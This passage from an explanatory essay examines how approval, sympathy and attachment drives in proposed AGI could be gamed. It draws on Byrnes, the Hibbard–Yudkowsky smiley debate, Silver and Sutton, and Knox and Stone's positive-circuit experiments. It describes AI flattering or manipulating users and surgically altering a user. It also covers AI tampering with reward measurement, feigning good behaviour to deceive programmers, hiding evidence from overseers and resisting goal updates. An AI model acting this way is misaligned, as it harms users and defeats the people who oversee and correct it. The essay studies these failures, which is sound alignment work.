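# How artificial drives for approval, empathy and attachment could be gamed in AGI

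## What artificial social drives are and what it means to game them

Artificial social drives are a proposed component of future AI systems. A system with these drives would find it rewarding in itself when someone is pleased with it, for example, or punishing in itself when someone is in pain. Humans seem to work this way. Most people want praise, company and their friends' happiness for their own sake, and much of human decency appears to come from these desires. Proponents hope that something similar would happen in a machine. But flattery can satisfy a desire for praise, and a dislike of other people's pain can lead to avoiding people who are in pain.

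Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training and a research fellow at Astera, has spent years on a version of this idea for what he calls brain-like AGI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that could do all the kinds of intellectual work that people do. A brain-like AGI would learn continually, on principles like those of the human brain, and its programmers would write its reward function, which produces the signals from which it learns its goals. No such system is publicly known to exist. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) assumes that early ones will pursue their reward with callous indifference to human welfare, and will lie and cheat when that gets them more reward. But people have a reward function too, and some of them turn out compassionate and helpful, so Byrnes looks for parts of the human one to imitate. He does not want to copy all of it,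 because that would bring bloodlust and teenage angst along with the compassion.

### How such a machine would learn what to want

Byrnes classes brain-like AGI as a form of actor-critic, model-based reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the learner tries something, receives a numerical score called a reward, and changes so that whatever led to a high score becomes more likely. The actor selects what to do or think next, and the critic continually estimates how much reward lies ahead. "Model-based" means that the learner also builds a model of the world and uses it to predict where a plan would lead before acting on it.

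In the textbook version, learning runs on the critic's mistakes. Write r for the reward that has just arrived and V for the critic's estimate of the reward still to come. Leaving out the usual discount on distant rewards, the error is

r + V(now) − V(a moment ago).

A positive error means that things went better than the critic estimated, so the critic raises its earlier estimate and the actor becomes more likely to repeat what it just did. A negative error has the opposite effects. The brain seems to contain a similar mechanism. An essay in the magazine *Asterisk* on Byrnes's theory notes that the responses of some dopamine neurons closely parallel such errors.

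The reward r comes from a reward function, which evolution set in humans but programmers can write however they like in a brain-like AGI. Byrnes regards their choice as by far the most important opportunity anyone has to influence what such an AGI will want.

It is an open question whether anyone will build AGI this way. According to the essay in *Asterisk*, engineers already use model-based reinforcement learning for games and robots, but no current AI learns fully continuously, and a large language model's knowledge stays fixed once training ends. Byrnes thinks that language models will not scale to general intelligence and that researchers will converge on something closer to the brain. Many AI researchers disagree, and the essay acknowledges that if they are right, his model of the brain has little to offer AI safety.

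Byrnes's *Social drives 1* (2025) uses "reward" only for a signal inside the learner. Cheese is not a reward in this sense, though eating it causes reward signals in the brain of a hungry mouse. The same cheese may cause none in a mouse that has just eaten. A negative reward signal is a punishment.

An innate drive is a built-in circuit, or its equivalent in code, that produces such signals. Hunger is the best-understood example. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2022), Byrnes describes a population of neurons in the hypothalamus, a small region deep in the brain, that appears to respond to undernourishment by producing the sensation of hunger, starting to reward the rest of the brain for getting food, and turning down fertility, growth and sensitivity to pain. This short program doesn't specify particular foods or where to get them.

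A desire is a learned goal that came to seem good because it was in mind just before reward arrived. Suppose a hungry woman who is new in town buys a cardamom bun at a bakery. The bun is excellent, and the first bites set off reward. Just before that, she had in mind the bun, the smell of the shop and perhaps its green door. A process called credit assignment raises the value of whatever was in mind at that moment, so the next morning the thought of the bakery appeals to her. Over a few more outings, she learns which of these things actually lead to buns, since other green doors don't. If the bakery changes hands and the buns turn stale, the desire fades. Byrnes remarks that someone who has a thoroughly miserable time doing something they used to like may try it once more, but probably not ten more times.

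A desire therefore lasts only while it matches a real pattern in the reward function, and this includes the desires that designers want an AI to have. If an AI is rewarded for smiles, its desire to help people will last only as long as helping keeps producing smiles. An easier way to produce smiles would be rewarded equally.

### Four social rewards

Byrnes derives the main human social drives from two questions about any other person who comes to mind. Does that person register as a friend or an enemy, and is that person currently thinking about the agent, meaning the person or machine that has the drive? The answers give four combinations, and Byrnes has made up a name for the stream of reward in each.

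| | The other person is not thinking about the agent | The other person is thinking about the agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | Sympathy Reward: their pleasure is rewarding and their suffering is punishing | Approval Reward: their good feeling about the agent is rewarding and their bad feeling is punishing |
| **Enemy** | Schadenfreude Reward: their suffering is rewarding and their pleasure is punishing | Provocation Reward: their bad feeling about the agent is rewarding, so the agent picks fights |

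The four streams all come from one innate mechanism, which Byrnes calls the "compassion / spite circuit". It responds to how another person seems to be feeling, and the friend-or-enemy setting determines whether that person's pleasure counts as good or bad. Byrnes imagines listing every thought and situation that triggers the circuit over someone's life. The items would fall into loose clusters, and each name in the table stands for the reward from one cluster.

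The right-hand column needs no separate mechanism. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), Byrnes uses the example of a woman called Zoe to explain this. Approval Reward fires most strongly when he and Zoe are paying attention to each other. If she seems to feel good then, he feels good, so he comes to want her to like him and what he is doing. A circuit that only tracked Zoe's mood would have this effect, because her mood during a conversation is often about the person she is talking to.

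Some people's feelings affect us more than others'. According to *Social drives 1*, the circuit's output grows with the brief bodily jolt that comes with noticing someone, which roughly tracks how much seems to be at stake with that person. Byrnes calls people who register as both friendly and important "friends and idols". A compliment from an admired teacher, for example, can stay with a student far longer than the same words from a stranger.

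For an AGI, Byrnes would keep the top row of the table and drop the bottom one. The easy way is to fix the friend-or-enemy setting permanently at "friend", so that Schadenfreude Reward and Provocation Reward never arise. He argues in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* that an AGI without spite could still stand up to bullies, because sympathy for the victims, together with ordinary reasoning about means and ends, is reason enough to fight them. He is less sure that the circuit would still work well. It relies on the agent briefly simulating what someone else feels, and an agent that lacks a major human emotion may simulate people badly. The AGI might therefore need a little spite, at a very low level or only during training, unless engineers find a workaround that the brain does not use.

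The table omits love and loneliness because Byrnes attributes them to other circuits. He sees little use for them in making AGI safe, since he thinks companionate love probably runs on much the same engineering principles as sympathy and approval. But others have proposed giving AI something like a mother's bond, so this section adds attachment to his two drives. An attachment drive makes closeness to a particular individual rewarding and separation from them painful. Newly hatched geese have a simple one. Between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, they fix on a conspicuous object nearby, almost always their mother, and follow it around from then on.

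### How firm the theory is

The compassion / spite circuit is a hypothesis. Byrnes places it in a handful of interconnected cell groups in the hypothalamus and brainstem, but he has not identified the groups, and he suspects that the friend row and the enemy row depend on different ones. The *Asterisk* writer, though sympathetic, calls the theory "far from validated in its details". The evidence in that essay does support the idea that the hypothalamus can contain a social drive, at least in mice. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard, for instance, traced circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and drive the animal to seek company. But nobody has found the compassion / spite circuit in the hypothalamus.

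The claim that people find approval rewarding in its own right has broader support. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution*, a philosophical paper, argues that approval and disapproval have worked as reinforcement and punishment since early in human history, and that norms spread partly by this means. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes argues from everyday life. Small children crave admiration even when they gain nothing else from it. He would be far happier to learn that Tom Hanks secretly thinks well of him than that some obscure official does, even if the official could do more for his career. The craving also varies a great deal from person to person and seems nearly absent in some psychopaths. He thinks this looks more like differing sensitivity to pain than like a trick that everyone learns because it works. Anyone can check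 these observations against people they know, but a determined skeptic could explain each of them by learning.

A commenter on *Social drives 1* questioned the table, citing cases that seem to land in the wrong box, such as envy of a friend who wins an award or real compassion for a wounded enemy soldier. Byrnes answered that envy is just frustration at seeing something one wants and cannot have, not a social instinct, and that the friend-or-enemy setting can flip within a second or two as attention moves from one aspect of a person to another. The commenter complained that Byrnes seemed to be adding parts to the model as he went. Byrnes acknowledged the risk of making up explanations after the fact and described much of his answer as low-confidence brainstorming. He also doubted that psychological experiments could settle these questions, since he could explain almost any result.

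That is a real weakness, because a setting that flips in a second, and that nobody can yet measure, will fit nearly any observation. The table is therefore safer as a way of sorting social situations than as a finding about the brain. The engineering proposal doesn't depend on that finding, since programmers could write code that rewards signs of approval whether or not the hypothalamus does anything similar. They would only have less assurance that the design has already been tested in nature.

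### Rewards that a thought can set off

A built-in circuit can respond to simple things, such as a sweet taste or a sudden noise, but social life is more complicated. Suppose an acquaintance makes a remark about politics that implies, to someone who follows the argument, that the listener is a fool. The listener understands it using language and political knowledge he picked up over decades, and no gene could specify in advance which of his neurons would come to represent that knowledge. Yet the remark stings at once. Something has to connect learned concepts to reactions that were there from birth. Cognitive scientists call this the symbol grounding problem.

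Byrnes's solution is upstream generalization, which means generalization inside the reward function, so that a thought or belief can trigger reward as a direct perception does. In his example, a big spider is either in plain view or out of sight, with good reason to believe it is nearby. Both situations are dangerous, so a good reward function would give negative reward in both. Evolution can build a circuit that detects the visible spider from crude cues such as a skittering shape, but it cannot build one for the hidden spider because the senses have nothing to detect. The only link between the two situations is that thoughts about them overlap.

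Now suppose that the reward function responds only to sight, and that the learner does all the generalizing from the rewards it receives. At first the learner will avoid Y as well, because Y resembles X. But since it is never punished in Y, it learns with experience to tell the two situations apart and stops minding Y. This leads to the absurd result that a person who sees a spider could feel better by closing their eyes, even though the spider is still there.

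Upstream generalization prevents this by adding a predictor to the reward function. The predictor uses activity from the learned world model to try to forecast what the innate circuit is about to do. Its inputs gain or lose influence depending on whether they help the forecast. Once the predictor has learned which thoughts go with spiders, its output can set off the innate circuit even when no spider is in view. The learner then receives real punishment in Y too, so it doesn't learn that Y is harmless, and closing its eyes brings no relief.

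The social drives depend on this. A person can suffer because a friend in another country is ill. Someone who realizes an hour after a puzzling conversation that the other person was complimenting them gets the reward at that moment, while alone, just from the thought. The predictor's output also doesn't have to match what the person believes on reflection. In *Social drives 2* (2025), Byrnes compares two people. One sits on a sealed box with a giant spider inside and is anxious despite knowing that it can't get out. The other is tempted to do something a friend would disapprove of, and complete confidence that the friend will never find out doesn't immediately remove the discomfort.

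But if thoughts can trigger reward, anything that steers thoughts can also steer reward. Imagining an admirer's reaction gives a weaker form of the reward from real approval, which Byrnes thinks is the source of pride. When thoughts can trigger distress at a friend's suffering, closing one's eyes no longer ends it, but thinking about something else still can.

### Two ways to game a drive

Gaming a drive means getting its reward, or escaping its punishment, without producing the result the drive is there to produce. In an AI, that result is whatever the designers intended, while in an animal it is the benefit that led evolution to favor the drive. Artificial sweetener, for example, tastes sweet but gives the body no energy. Gaming a drive doesn't require cunning. A gosling that hatches away from its mother may become attached to a boot or a cardboard box and follow it, which gives the gosling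 the comfort of closeness but no protection.

An agent can game its own reward without anyone tempting it to. *Social drives 2* traces both good and bad conduct to the wish for credit and the fear of blame. At their best, these produce a desire to help, but they can also lead people to feign ignorance of problems, jockey for credit, sugar-coat bad news and lie. Credit assignment can reinforce such behavior because it works on whatever came before the reward, and a person may look pleased as quickly after a comforting lie as after a favor. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes expects an AGI that works for people's immediate approval to tell them what they want to hear, and one that works for their eventual approval to brainwash them.

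An outsider can also exploit the drive, even though the agent may be doing what its designers wanted. If Alice cares how Bob feels, Bob can influence her by being miserable or by pretending to be. Alice then helps a person who seems to need help. If Bob is pretending, he is feeding her drive a false signal, but she is not taking a shortcut to satisfy it. Byrnes cites the psychologist Martha Stout's observation that sociopaths tend to use the "pity play", an appeal to other people's sympathy. He suggests that this has no downside for them because they feel little or no Approval Reward themselves.

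Around powerful people, gaming one's own drive is hard to separate from gaming someone else's. A ruler's Approval Reward makes agreeable company pleasant, so he games his own drive by filling his court with flatterers. The courtiers also influence his drive, though many may not be scheming, because approval from someone important is especially rewarding and they want it themselves. Byrnes, who considers himself unusually frank, reports that he felt a strong urge to please famous people he admires on the few occasions he talked to them. An AI with an approval drive and many admiring users could end up in the ruler's position or the courtiers'.

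Each of the three drives can fail in its own way. An agent with an approval drive can flatter its caregivers (the people who raise, train or supervise it), telling them what pleases them instead of what is true or useful. AI researchers call this sycophancy. An agent with a sympathy drive can look away from someone who is suffering, which ends its own discomfort but does not help the sufferer. An agent with an attachment drive can become possessive, holding on to a person because closeness is rewarding, even when that person would be better off without the agent.

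## Rewarding an AI for human smiles and satisfaction

The most direct way to give an AI a social drive is to reward it when people look happy. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed this in a magazine column, *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001). He didn't trust rules such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, because rules are always ambiguous somewhere and a superintelligent machine could search them for loopholes. Instead, he wanted machines to be motivated by love for all humans.

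Engineers would first train fairly simple machines to recognize happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire this learned recognition into a much more capable machine as its reward function, so that it would be rewarded when people are happy and punished when they are unhappy. The capable machine would also learn to predict people's later happiness, and its reward would include those predictions along with predictions of health and wealth. The idea is close to what Byrnes calls Sympathy Reward, but it relies on recognizing outward signs of emotion.

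Hibbard saw some of the dangers. A machine that maximized average happiness might earn reward by letting unhappy people die, so he took as his model a mother who values each child and puts her effort where it is most needed. Love also usually includes wanting to be with someone, and he noticed that a machine with this desire might force its company on people. He suggested rewarding it when people want to be with it instead. He thought it very dangerous to give the machine any interests of its own.

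### The argument about tiny smiling faces

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, thought that this design would kill everyone. In a 2003 mailing list exchange, he argued that a euphoric drug or enormous numbers of tiny mannequins would satisfy a reward for happy faces and voices. The design would seem to work as long as the AI could not replace people with mannequins, or calculated that it would lose the fight if it tried.

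Hibbard (2003) replied on the list that this described a simple stimulus-response machine. He argued that an intelligent mind builds a model of the world and learns from it that happiness goes with family, food, freedom, friends and meaningful work. A baby starts by liking warmth, milk and smiles, and grows into someone who loves their mother. Hibbard added that he loves to hear happiness in his wife's voice but has never considered drugging her, or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

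This example assumes that the AI's reward would work like Hibbard's own. Upstream generalization could explain his reaction, since in a human the thought "this is only a tape" can spoil the reward. A recognizer that receives only sound would give the same reward for the tape as for the wife. Even if the AI understood human happiness in depth, its reward would still depend on the recognizer.

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in a 2006 draft book chapter, where he asked whether Hibbard's AI would fill the galaxy with molecular pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard (2006) replied in an email about the draft that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recognizer better than any human, and that tiny smiley faces would not fool it. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he objected more sharply that Yudkowsky was assuming an AI clever enough to take over the galaxy but too stupid to tell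 a smiley from a human face.

Yudkowsky answered that telling two things apart is different from classifying them the way someone wants. Any computer can tell a smiley from a human face because the two images contain different data, but nothing in the images determines whether both should count as a "smile". In his second reply, Yudkowsky (2006) imagined an AI trained on a few smiles as positive examples, with dogs, cats, boats and cars as negative ones. Later it encounters molecular smileys. A rule that counts them as smiles fits the training examples exactly as well as a rule that doesn't.

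In *Magical Categories* (2008), an essay on the same dispute, Yudkowsky counts the possible rules for classifying black-and-white images, 256 pixels on a side, as "smile" or "not smile". Each image has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images. A rule must classify every one of them, so there are 2^(2^65,536) possible rules. Labeled examples eliminate only the rules that misclassify them. The learning method selects one of the remaining rules, which may not be the one its designers would choose.

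Yudkowsky illustrated this with a story about US Army researchers who trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. It did perfectly on photographs they had held back for testing, but no better than chance in the Pentagon's tests. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognize the weather. Yudkowsky says he never found an original source and that the story may not be true. It illustrates the problem but isn't evidence of how often it happens.

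Hibbard had already revised his proposal in 2004, replacing the fixed recognizer with two learning processes that run together. One continues learning to recognize people and their happiness, and is rewarded when people agree with its judgments. The other learns how to act, and is rewarded when the first process currently classifies people as happy. In his third message of the debate, Hibbard (2006) argued that an AI rewarded for agreeing with people would learn the human consensus, and that humans overwhelmingly agree that a molecular smiley is not a human. He no longer supported hard-wired recognition, and said he would intervene if someone tried to build a superintelligence from his 2001 column.

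Yudkowsky thought the new design had the same flaw, now in the human agreement used to train the recognizer. An AI could manufacture things that count as agreement, such as tiny speakers that chirp "Good job!". People could correct such mistakes while the AI was weak, but Yudkowsky (2006), in his first reply, pointed out that a weak AI would never make this one. It can't fill the galaxy with smileys, so nobody gets the chance to label them "not a smile". One person's frown would count for little against trillions of smileys once the AI was powerful enough to make them.

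Hibbard has turned out to be closer to the truth about what a capable AI would know. Today's AI models can distinguish a picture of a smiley from a happy person. But that knowledge protects people only if the reward depends on it, and in Hibbard's original design a separate recognizer determines what earns reward. The revised design would do better because the recognizer could keep learning, but it would still rely on human reactions that the AI can influence.

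### Pleasing, changing and tampering

Hibbard eventually gave up the idea for a different reason. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), he still considered the smiley argument mistaken. The real error, he wrote, was that the AI would modify humans to make them easier to satisfy. This applied even to his later versions, in which the AI was supposed to value people's "long-term life satisfaction" instead of their smiles. Since he now accepted that the design would fail, he called the smiley argument moot.

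Suppose a household assistant has a camera and a microphone, and a program scores how happy the owner, Maria, seems. The score is the assistant's reward. The assistant's actions affect Maria's circumstances, which affect how she feels. Her feelings show in her face and voice, which the program turns into a score. The assistant can raise the score by acting at different points in this chain of causes.

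The assistant can please Maria, as its designers intended. Much of what it does to please her is fine, such as cooking a good dinner, fixing the heating or reminding her to call her sister. But praising a bad business plan may please her too, as has already happened with language models trained on user ratings. A program that scores Maria's expression over the next minute won't detect when the assistant has pleased her without helping her.

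The assistant can also change Maria. If she is hard to satisfy, it can lower her expectations, make her dependent on it, or drug her. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014) describes an extreme case in which an AI first earns reward by helping a human, then operates on the human's brain so that the reward comes whether it helps or not. The human's happiness may be real in this case. An AGI with Sympathy Reward could have a similar reason to force bliss on people.

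The assistant can also tamper with the measurement. It can hold a photograph of a smiling Maria in front of the camera, or get into the program and set the score to its maximum. Yudkowsky's molecular smileys are another example, because they give the recognizer something to count when nobody is happy. Researchers often call an agent's direct stimulation of its own reward "wireheading", after experiments in the 1950s in which rats pressed a bar to send current into the reward centers of their brains. Hibbard recounts a theoretical version from 2011, in which Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau gave agents the option of a "delusion box" that lets an agent alter what it observes. They showed that reinforcement-learning agents would choose it.

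Pleasing people is hard to distinguish from changing them. A piano teacher makes her pupil able to enjoy music that used to bore him, and nobody calls that manipulation. Even a compliment changes what someone believes. The brain surgery seems wrong because Maria would have refused it and because its purpose is to make her score easier to raise. A measure of her happiness afterward can't detect either fact.

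Even the weakest system can please people. The ability needed to change them depends on the method. An assistant that can hold a conversation can flatter someone into wanting more flattery, but reliable brainwashing would require a very detailed understanding of the person, and surgery would also require the power to override a refusal. Tampering with the reward depends more on access than on intelligence, since a simple program could stumble on an unprotected file that contains its score. Replacing humanity with mannequins would require advanced manufacturing and the ability to defeat everyone who objected.

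Good behavior in a weak system is therefore poor evidence about a strong one. *Magical Categories* illustrates this with a perfect smile detector that agrees with Hibbard about every human face. The AI would behave well in its "childhood", when it could get smiles only by pleasing its programmers. With enough power, it would fix people's faces in permanent smiles and start copying them. A commenter on the essay thought that even in childhood, an AI that understood how many smiles copying could produce would behave well mainly to deceive its programmers. If every smile counts equally, the few it gets by pleasing them are negligible in comparison.

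That conclusion assumes an AI that plans far ahead and wants as much reward as possible, but learning from reward doesn't guarantee that desire. According to Byrnes, credit assignment attaches value to whatever was in mind before the reward, so an assistant that has only ever earned reward by helping Maria might simply want to help her. It might reject tampering, just as someone who has never tried heroin can believe it feels wonderful and still refuse it. But someone who tries heroin may come to crave it, and if the assistant tampered once, by accident or out of curiosity, the large reward would teach it to tamper again.

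### Silver and Sutton's rewards from experience

The idea of learning from human reactions came back in 2025 with much more prominent backers, David Silver and Richard Sutton. Silver led the work on AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, and Sutton co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning. Their essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* argues that AI has relied too heavily on imitating human data and that future agents will learn mostly from the results of their own actions.

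Silver and Sutton object to "human prejudgment". When a language model proposes a cake recipe, a human rater typically scores it though nobody has baked the cake. They prefer "grounded" rewards, which come from the consequences. For example, someone bakes the cake, eats it and reports whether it tasted good. A person can also report how tired an exercise program left them, or whether a headache went away. Many grounded signals, such as profit, exam results, energy consumption and heart rate, need no report.

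A single signal would be a bad goal for a general assistant, so they suggest having a neural network produce the reward. The network receives the agent's interactions with the user and the environment, and selects or combines signals to suit the user's goal. For a user who asks to get fitter, the reward might depend on heart rate, hours of sleep and steps walked. For a user who wants to learn Spanish, it might be an exam result.

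Users correct the system by saying how satisfied they are, and this feedback adjusts the network. Silver and Sutton describe the arrangement as optimization on two levels. Write x for the measured signals, g for the user's goal and w for the network's adjustable settings. The reward is then

r = f(x, g; w).

On the lower level, the agent learns to act so that r is high. On the upper level, training adjusts w so that the agent's behavior satisfies the user. If the fitness assistant pushes its user to walk 40,000 steps on a sprained ankle, the user complains, and the network learns to give steps less weight. A small amount of human feedback can thus steer a large amount of independent learning.

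Silver and Sutton apply the same reasoning to the thought experiment of an AI that turns the whole Earth into paperclips. People would show concern long before the AI got that far, and the reward function could change in response. Managers do something similar when they set a target, see that employees are gaming it, and revise it. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee perfect alignment, and they warn that agents that act on their own for long periods leave people fewer chances to intervene.

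Like Hibbard's 2004 revision, this design has one process that learns how to act and another that learns what to reward, with human reactions training the second. The newer design is more flexible, since it can use a blood test or an exam as well as a facial expression. But its top-level measure is still satisfaction, which can rise because the user is better off, because the agent has talked the user into being content, or because something has corrupted the feedback.

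Byrnes shares their expectation that powerful AI will learn from its own experience, which is partly why their plan worries him. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he argues that the plan would produce AIs that are callously indifferent to human welfare. Developers of reinforcement-learning agents usually run the agent, notice that it is doing something they don't want, change the reward function or the training, and run it again. This is a reasonable way to develop an agent that plays video games, but Byrnes expects it to fail eventually with an agent that understands its own situation, because such an agent can behave well for as long as its developers are able to change it.

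In the paperclip example, the disagreement is over Silver and Sutton's assumption that people will see the problem while they can still do something about it. That is plausible for a clumsy agent, which would cause visible trouble early. But an agent that can predict human concern could prevent it by hiding the evidence or reassuring everyone. Hibbard's book describes a closely related problem. If an agent's designers plan to update its goals, the agent may calculate that the update would make its current goals harder to achieve, and then act to remove the update.

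Silver and Sutton's best answer is probably that mistakes will come gradually. Agents that learn in the physical world are slowed by having to wait for the results of their actions (a new drug still takes months to test), which gives people time to notice problems that are visible and reversible. This delay offers much less protection against an agent that slowly gets better at persuading its users that all is well, since their satisfaction would rise the whole time.

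### How much a better detector would help

In 2006, Hibbard answered the smiley argument by saying that future recognizers would be better than any human. Better measurement can remove many counterfeits and make pleasing someone more like helping them. If a recognizer can tell Maria from a photograph of her, the AI gains nothing by showing it the photograph. A recognizer that looks at her life over several years would also penalize much flattery, because praise for a bad business plan tends to lead to bankruptcy.

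Even a more accurate recognizer can't remove all tampering, because its result has to reach the part of the system that learns, and an agent that can write the maximum score there has no need to fool the recognizer. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Hibbard proposes changing what the agent evaluates. The agent learns a model of the world from its observations, and its goal refers to the state of the world in that model, not to the observations. An assistant of this kind would gain nothing by covering the camera with a photograph, because Maria would still be unhappy in its model.

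The method therefore depends on the model's accuracy. Hibbard gives the example of an agent that mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots itself in the head while trying to dry its hair. He expects the method to work in the physical world, but not in every conceivable environment. The proposal is mathematical, and it requires designers to find what represents "Maria is happy" in a model that the machine has learned for itself.

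Changing people survives even a perfect detector. If surgery leaves Maria blissfully content, a perfect detector will correctly report that she is blissfully content. Hibbard's remedy in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* is to ask a different person, or rather the same person at a different time. Write U(judge, outcome) for the value that a judge gives to an outcome, between 0 and 1. His earlier formula, in simplified notation, was

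U(Maria afterward, life afterward),

which the AI can raise by altering the judge. He replaced it with

U(Maria now, life afterward).

Suppose Maria would rate her life at 0.7 after ordinary help and at 1 after the surgery, but today she would rate life after the surgery at 0.05. The AI operates on her under the earlier formula. Under the later one, it gives her ordinary help, because nothing it does later can change what she thinks today.

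To get these ratings, Hibbard proposes building the AI in two stages. The first-stage system only learns, by watching people talk with separate assistants, one per person, and it produces a model of the world that includes models of those people. Before the second-stage system acts, it lets the model of present-day Maria explore a simulation of the future and rate it, does the same for everyone else, and averages the ratings. In 2001, Hibbard had warned against maximizing average happiness, but here the average covers a fixed list of people, so killing someone unhappy would not remove them from it.

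Nobody can build such a system today, and it might not be safe if they could. Present-day Maria can judge only what the simulation shows her, so a misleading simulation would bring manipulation back. She may also be wrong. People who take up an instrument, leave a cult or have children often come to value things they would have rated badly beforehand, and an AI that always deferred to their earlier selves would hold them back. Hibbard wants the AI to adapt as human values evolve. But if it consults people's later selves, it again has an incentive to influence what they become.

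## Agents trained on human praise that learned to exploit it

While Hibbard and Yudkowsky argued about machines that nobody could build, researchers let people train much simpler programs by praising and scolding them. Companies later trained language models on their users' ratings. In both cases, some of the systems learned to get approval without doing what people wanted.

The computer scientists W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced one of the early systems, TAMER, in 2009. A person watches an agent play a simple game and presses one key to reward it (+1) or another to punish it (−1). Pressing faster makes the feedback stronger. Because people take a moment to react, TAMER credits each press to what the agent did a fraction of a second earlier. It learns to predict how the trainer would rate each action and takes the action with the highest predicted rating. People have used it to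 teach agents to play Tetris and to get a simulated car up a hill by rocking it back and forth.

TAMER is unusual in reinforcement learning because it considers only the next rating. Most agents also count later rewards, but at a discount set by a number called the discount factor, written γ. A reward k steps away is worth γ^k times its face value, so at γ = 0 only the next reward counts, and at γ = 1 distant rewards count as much as immediate ones. Programmers who write their own reward functions rarely set γ below 0.9. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) found that researchers who used human feedback had tended to set it much lower, and traced this to how people give praise.

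### Praise that leads in circles

People who train an agent praise it more than they punish it, even when it is doing badly. In an experiment by Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal, 16 of 18 people gave more rewards than punishments in the first quarter of training, when the agent was generally at its worst. Knox and Stone reviewed records from 46 people who had trained TAMER agents on Tetris or the car task. Forty-five gave more reward than punishment, and one gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris agents couldn't clear even ten lines a game, but their trainers still rewarded them more than they punished them.

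An illustrative example shows why this matters. An agent stands at one end of a corridor, four steps from the goal. Its trainer gives +1 for each step forward and −0.5 for each step back, and the session ends at the goal. Walking straight there earns 4. But if the agent steps forward and back for 40 steps, it earns

20 × 1 − 20 × 0.5 = 10,

and it can keep going. An agent that weighs only the next reward never finds this out. At every point it compares +1 with −0.5, so it steps forward and walks to the goal.

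An agent doesn't have to look very far ahead to go wrong. Suppose it is one step short of the goal. Finishing is worth 1, and then the rewards stop. Stepping back and forth forever brings −0.5 and then a discounted 1 on each lap, and each lap counts γ² times as much as the one before, so the total is

(γ − 0.5) / (1 − γ²).

At γ = 0.8 this comes to about 0.83, which is less than 1, so the agent finishes. At γ = 0.9 it comes to about 2.1, and the agent turns back.

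Knox and Stone use the term "positive circuit" for a loop like this, which returns the agent to where it started with more reward than punishment. At γ = 1, repeating the circuit forever yields infinite total reward, so no finite reward for finishing can exceed it. The trainer in the corridor could remove the circuit by punishing each step back as heavily as they reward each step forward, but few people seem to train that way.

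Knox and Stone first looked for positive circuits in old data. They took the predictions that TAMER had learned from 19 people who had trained the car, and used each set as the reward function for a new agent that could look further ahead. With γ = 1, all 19 agents ended up with the worst possible score, and with γ = 0.99, 18 did. In nearly every case, the failing agents collected more predicted praise than the agents that got up the hill. Knox and Stone watched five of the agents trained at γ = 1, and each was driving in a circuit. However, the trainers had been teaching an agent that looked only one step ahead, and they might have given different feedback to one that planned.

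A second experiment removed this problem by having people train the planning agents directly. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, taught a simulated robot to find water in a maze of 30 cells, where the shortest route took 19 steps. Each robot used one of five discount factors, which set how much weight it gave to future rewards. Robots that looked further ahead reached the water less often. At each discount factor, the robots that never reached it had received a higher ratio of praise to punishment than any that did. Knox and Stone examined the rewards that the robots had learned to predict and found at least one positive circuit in 35 of 42 cases. Half of the trainers who punished more than they praised had also left at least one.

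Some trainers adapted. When the robot looked far ahead, most of them gave more punishment than reward, and one reported that the robot hardly responded to the reward key. But adapting means giving up the usual way of encouraging a learner, and Knox and Stone wanted a method that works with the feedback people naturally give.

One solution is to have the agent look only one step ahead, but then the trainer has to teach every move. Another is to put the agent back at the start when it reaches the end of the corridor, so that finishing no longer ends its praise. If the trainer keeps praising it, 40 steps of walking to the goal earn 40, while 40 steps of going back and forth still earn only 10. When Knox and Stone repeated the maze experiment with this change, the robots did about equally well at every discount factor below 1.

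The robots that gave the most weight to future reward also learned something about the purpose of the task. Knox and Stone blocked the usual route and tested the robots that had learned to reach the water reliably. With a discount factor (γ) of 0.99, 9 of 19 found another route, compared with 1 of 14 at 0.9 and none at lower values.

This is somewhat encouraging for an approval drive, because an AGI with a lifelong drive would not lose its source of praise whenever it finished a job. But the robots in the maze could recalculate the value of every cell about 40 times per step, which is impossible in a large world. Knox and Stone therefore tested robots that mostly updated their estimates for places they could soon reach. These took a median of 250 steps to find the water for the first time, compared with 70 for the others. Knox and Stone suspect that praise was again the cause. A place the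 robot has never visited starts with a value of zero, while places where it has spent time have gathered praise, so it keeps going back to them. An AGI would plan better than these robots, but it too could choose familiar work that has always earned praise over unfamiliar work that people need more.

### What people mean by praise

Someone who says "good dog" is usually trying to tell the dog something, but the corridor agent treats praise as a quantity to maximize. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues) illustrates the difference with a two-year-old whose parents give him candy for using the toilet. He could conclude that using the toilet is a good way to get candy, but his parents may expect him to infer from the candy that using the toilet is the right thing to do.

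The two kinds of learner behave alike in many situations, but they respond differently to a positive circuit. A learner who treats praise as information learns from the corridor that forward is right and backward is wrong, and has no reason to repeat the lesson, while a learner who tries to accumulate praise goes back for more. A teacher who expected the second kind of learner would avoid creating positive circuits, so researchers can find out which kind people expect by checking whether their feedback contains any.

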